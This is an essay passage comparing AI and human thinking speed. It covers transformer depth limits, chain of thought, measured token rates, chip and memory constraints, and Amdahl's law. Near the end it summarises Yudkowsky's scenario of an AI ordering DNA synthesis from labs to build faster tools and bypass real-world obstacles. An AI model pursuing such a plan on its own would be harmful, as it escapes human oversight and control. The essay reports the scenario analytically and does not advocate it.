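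Aaronson expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but that would not settle whether TC equals P, because P ≠ NP is about whether solutions that are easy to check can be hard to find. If TC equals P, every problem in P has a shallow method. The argument for long chains would then rest only on the computing resources that parallel methods need, which could still be enormous.

### Written reasoning and serial depth

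Language models have a limit similar to the hundred-step rule. Most of them are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. One forward pass therefore has the same depth however hard the question is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer in one forward pass inside TC⁰, the class of problems that networks of constant depth can solve. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the length of the text.

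Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the result of one pass can feed into another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Such a model could solve the circuit value problem by writing down the value of one gate after another.

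How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains almost nothing. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could check in one reading. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also credits to them. These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable settings, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the results do not show that a model can learn to use its steps well.

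Repeating a process does not always add useful depth. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, starts from random noise and refines it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model whose single pass is in TC⁰ cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰, even with infinitely many passes. In practice, image quality stops improving after about 300 passes.

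### People with time, paper and computers

An obvious objection to Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom is that the hundred-step limit applies to quick mental acts, but people can also reason for hours and write things down as language models do. Bostrom notes that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation that a computer can.

But conscious reasoning is far slower than the neural steps that produce it. McClelland and colleagues estimated that a person's state of mind changes two or three times a second. If each change completed one step of a procedure, a million steps would take between 93 and 139 hours without a break. The earlier figure of 83 minutes applies only if a single neural step can complete one step of the procedure, which requires the brain to have the right connections already. People also make mistakes, and someone who got 99.9 per cent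 of steps right would have only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

People can give such work to a computer, which will finish a million simple steps in about a millisecond. They do this for weather forecasts, where each moment of simulated weather depends on the one before. In this sense, a person with a laptop already has the fast serial processing that the brain lacks.

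Bostrom does not take up this objection. But the fast processing he has in mind would be integrated with the brain's pattern-matching, and a laptop is not. A person using a laptop has to notice that a calculation would help, put it into words or code, and read the result. At the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a request of 300 bits takes half a minute to enter, which is 30,000 times as long as the one-millisecond calculation. This delay hardly matters for one weather forecast. But if a line of thought needed a thousand such calculations, each depending on the last, the person would spend more than eight hours entering requests for calculations that take one second in total.

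A mind with fast serial processing built in could also use it where people cannot use a computer, such as in the half-second before they know what they are looking at. Bostrom does not name a cognitive task that would benefit from this. Planning may be a better candidate than vision, since the brain already recognises objects in a few dozen steps or fewer. Liu and colleagues report that programs played the board game Hex better the more possible continuations they examined before each move, and that only programs that searched in this way achieved perfect play.

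## How much faster than people do AI systems work?

Leading language models write roughly 15 to 20 times as fast as people speak. That is far below the 10,000-fold and 10-million-fold figures that come from comparing transistors with neurons, mainly because a chip needs thousands of clock cycles to do anything useful for a language model.

### From clock cycles to tokens

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains the difference between a chip's clock speed and an AI's speed using the A100, an older Nvidia chip that runs at 1.41 GHz. Each clock cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds, but reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays included, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation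 in a neural network. To get close to its advertised performance, it needs bigger multiplications, which take about 100 microseconds each.

Erdil assumed a typical model with about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in sequence:

200 multiplications × 100 µs = 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens per second

The model must finish each token before starting the next, so at 20 milliseconds per token, any single answer is limited to 50 tokens per second. The chip can work on many people's answers at the same time, but this doesn't make any of them arrive sooner.

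The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication assumes that the chip is used efficiently. A company willing to waste most of the chip's capacity could go faster. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds, which gives about 1,100 tokens per second.

### Measured speeds

The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates speed by dividing the number of tokens in a response by the total time for the request, including the wait for the first token (*Comparison of Models*). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports 45 to 49 tokens per second for OpenAI's model, released in September 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 55 to 69 for Anthropic's model of the same month. Both models have since had more capable successors. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 for a leading Chinese model. Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second still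 describes ordinary service well, even though the chips have improved.

Specialised hardware is much faster. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for an OpenAI model on chips made by Er's company, Cerebras. NVIDIA reports 3,431 tokens per second for a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, on its Groq 3 LPX system. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, Artificial Analysis measured that speed on a private system before release, while the competing figures came from services open to customers. Nakamura's *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (2026) cites Cerebras's figure of more than 4,400 for GPT-OSS-120B. The highest speed, 16,960, comes from the start-up Taalas, as Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports. Taalas builds a single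 small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into the chip.

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 240. That is about 3.3 tokens per second for speech and 5.3 for reading, using the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech | Multiple of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | 14–15 | 8–9 |
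| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 17–21 | 10–13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 23 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 | 640 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 1,300 | 830 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 16,960 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

Erdil described 50 tokens per second as not far from human reading speed, but on these figures it is about nine times as fast.

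### Why a token is not a unit of thought

The table compares rates of producing text, but the amount of thinking behind a text varies widely. GPT-6 Astra has several effort settings and writes at nearly the same speed on all of them. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it takes 3.1 minutes for an average task on the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes on the highest, because it writes about five times as many tokens. On the highest setting, it reasons for 200 seconds before its answer begins. People also do much of their thinking without putting it into words, so their speaking rate is a poor measure of how fast they think.

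Erdil noted that GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but argued that it was fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. The ranking depends on the task, since a calculator is faster than either model at arithmetic. One reply to Erdil's essay suggested comparing times only on tasks that both a person and a machine can do, and put the language models of the day at 10 to 100 times human speed on those tasks. This is a better comparison, though it leaves out whatever the machine can't do. Some tasks also take today's models a long time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI estimates about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

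Counting the steps a model runs in sequence allows a more direct comparison with the hundred-step rule. If each layer counts as one step, a forward pass through a hundred-layer model takes a hundred steps. At 60 tokens per second, the model makes 30 passes in the half-second a person takes to name a picture, so it runs through 3,000 layers in sequence, thirty times the brain's hundred steps. If one neural step does the work of five to eight layers, as Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of a rat neuron suggested, the advantage falls to about four to six times.

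This estimate is rough. OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-6 Astra, so a hundred layers is a guess. Some systems also produce several tokens per pass by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. These systems write faster without going through more layers per second.

### Memory, communication and energy

To produce each token, a chip has to use the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. If each weight takes one byte and the memory delivers five trillion bytes per second, the chip can fetch those 49 billion weights only about a hundred times a second, however fast its clock runs. Once fetched, the weights can be used for many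 people's requests at once, so serving many people together is much cheaper per person than serving one person very quickly.

Cerebras avoids most of this traffic by making chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Taalas goes further and builds the model's weights into the circuits, but it has to manufacture a new chip for each substantially different model.

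Engineers can also divide each multiplication among many chips, which then combine their results. According to NVIDIA, every transfer between chips begins with a fixed delay while they set up a link and resolve any conflicts. If each of Erdil's 200 multiplications involved one microsecond of this delay, the model could produce at most 5,000 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic took no time. Groq 3 LPX reduces the delay by scheduling every transfer among its 256 chips in advance, down to the clock cycle.

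Energy limits how much of this speed companies can sell. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, and hardware that gives one user very fast answers usually produces fewer total tokens with that power. In December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint system intended to produce more tokens per megawatt. Nvidia chips process the user's prompt in parallel, since all its words are already available, and Cerebras chips generate the answer one token at a time.

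### The dispute over the 10,000-fold figure

These measurements don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that machines could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than people, since no one has built hardware for that purpose. But the two writers said the estimate would hold even on "modern hardware", and readers have argued online over whether this is reasonable.

Critics thought a thousand transistor operations was far too few for one neural spike. A neuron has a thousand or more synapses, each synapse needs at least one arithmetic operation, and each arithmetic operation uses thousands of transistors. Defenders replied that the thousand includes only operations done in sequence, and that a multiplication takes about eight clock cycles, which leaves room for a good many multiplications.

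Another critic estimated how fast a real chip, the H100, could simulate 7,000 neurons all connected to one another. The critic treated one round of spikes as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices, which takes the chip about a millisecond, making it only ten times faster than the neurons. This overstates the work, because that multiplication would advance 7,000 separate networks at once. One round in a single network requires multiplying a matrix by one list of 7,000 numbers, or 49 million multiplications. At two bytes per weight and five trillion bytes per second, fetching the weights takes about 20 microseconds, which makes the chip about 500 times faster than the neurons. This is still well short of 10,000, and simulating a whole brain would need a great many chips exchanging signals.

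Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "modern hardware". The 10,000-fold figure is defensible if the term means present-day transistors arranged in whatever way suits the task, but it is much too high for the AI chips that companies now use.

Better-suited hardware would be expensive. One writer, replying to Erdil, calculated that giving each of 175 billion weights its own multiplying circuit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and that such hardware might run a brain-like network a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300 kHz. The first writer then proposed using thousands of smaller chips with their own clocks, joined by optical links. This removes the need for a shared clock, but signals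 still take time to travel between chips.

### One fast worker or many slow ones

A company can finish a job sooner by running more copies of a model or by running one copy faster, and the elapsed time alone doesn't show which it did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or about 2,000 lines an hour around the clock.

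At ten tokens per line, a single model writing 60 tokens per second could produce that much code in about 25 hours. The rest of the 11 days must have gone to work such as reasoning, testing and correcting mistakes. If several agents worked at once, writing out the code took an even smaller share of the time. The port is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten a large project, but it doesn't measure how fast AI thinks.

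Erdil thought that total computing power would matter more than the speed of any one system. This is probably right for work like the port, where separate agents can handle separate files, but less convincing for a problem in which every step depends on the last.

### What faster thinking achieves

Most projects include some waiting, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, then:

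overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting for experiments. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it takes a little over two hours, and the whole project takes 10.09 days, about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster, because the experiments would still take 10 days. Thinking only 15 times faster would already make the project 6.25 times faster, so a modest speedup in thinking achieves most of the possible gain.

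Er reports a speedup of about the size Amdahl's law would predict. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If the standard version wrote about 60 tokens per second, the fast one wrote up to 12.5 times as quickly, and the law implies that about a tenth of the original time was spent on something other than writing tokens.

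In other work the waits are longer. Nakamura describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, tracked down a fault in a graphics driver with help from AI. The repair was a single line, but finding it took 24 trial patches and 18 restarts. If each restart and test took five minutes, the 18 rounds would take an hour and a half no matter how fast the AI wrote. Institutions can be slower still. The chip maker AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies reports that AMD expected to complete the purchase in the last quarter of the year if regulators approved, a wait that the speed of Taalas's chip does not shorten.

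In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues against treating such delays as fixed. He contrasts a heap of uranium bricks, which won't push out the rod that slows its reaction, with a rational agent, which looks for ways to "overcome, bypass, or intelligently reconfigure its activities around an obstacle". In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that return the finished molecules in as little as 72 hours, then uses the molecules to build much faster tools. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, 72 hours would seem like eight years, but the longest waits would come only at the start, before it had those tools.

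In the 100-day project, cutting the waiting from ten days to five would raise the overall speed-up from 9.9 to almost 20, so a fast thinker would have a strong reason to shorten it. It could plan each experiment more carefully, run several at once or replace some with calculations. How much waiting it could avoid depends on the obstacle. Torvalds might have needed fewer restarts if each trial patch had recorded more information, but even a very clever agent could not make a slow-growing crop ripen in a day. An agent that obeys the law also has to wait for a regulator's decision, though it may be able to prepare a better application.

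Speed also can't give a mind an ability it lacks. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, because more time wouldn't enable a dog to learn algebra. This is a strong objection to the idea that speed alone can make a weak system brilliant. Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip writes about 360 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but nobody would choose it for research in mathematics. The objection is much weaker against a fast mind of human ability, which could write down its results and build on them, as people did over the centuries that produced modern science.

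Even for a capable mind, the returns from extra speed may diminish. Yudkowsky also describes a pessimistic case in which better results on most interesting problems require exponentially more computing. If looking one move further ahead in a game takes ten times as much work, a mind that runs 1,000 times faster sees only three moves further. GPT-6 Astra's results flatten in a similar way. Raising its effort from low to high increases the time per task from 3.1 to 8 minutes and its score on Artificial Analysis's index from 43 to 55, but the next 11 minutes add only two points. Hardware ten times faster could deliver the top score in about two minutes, but might not raise that score by much.
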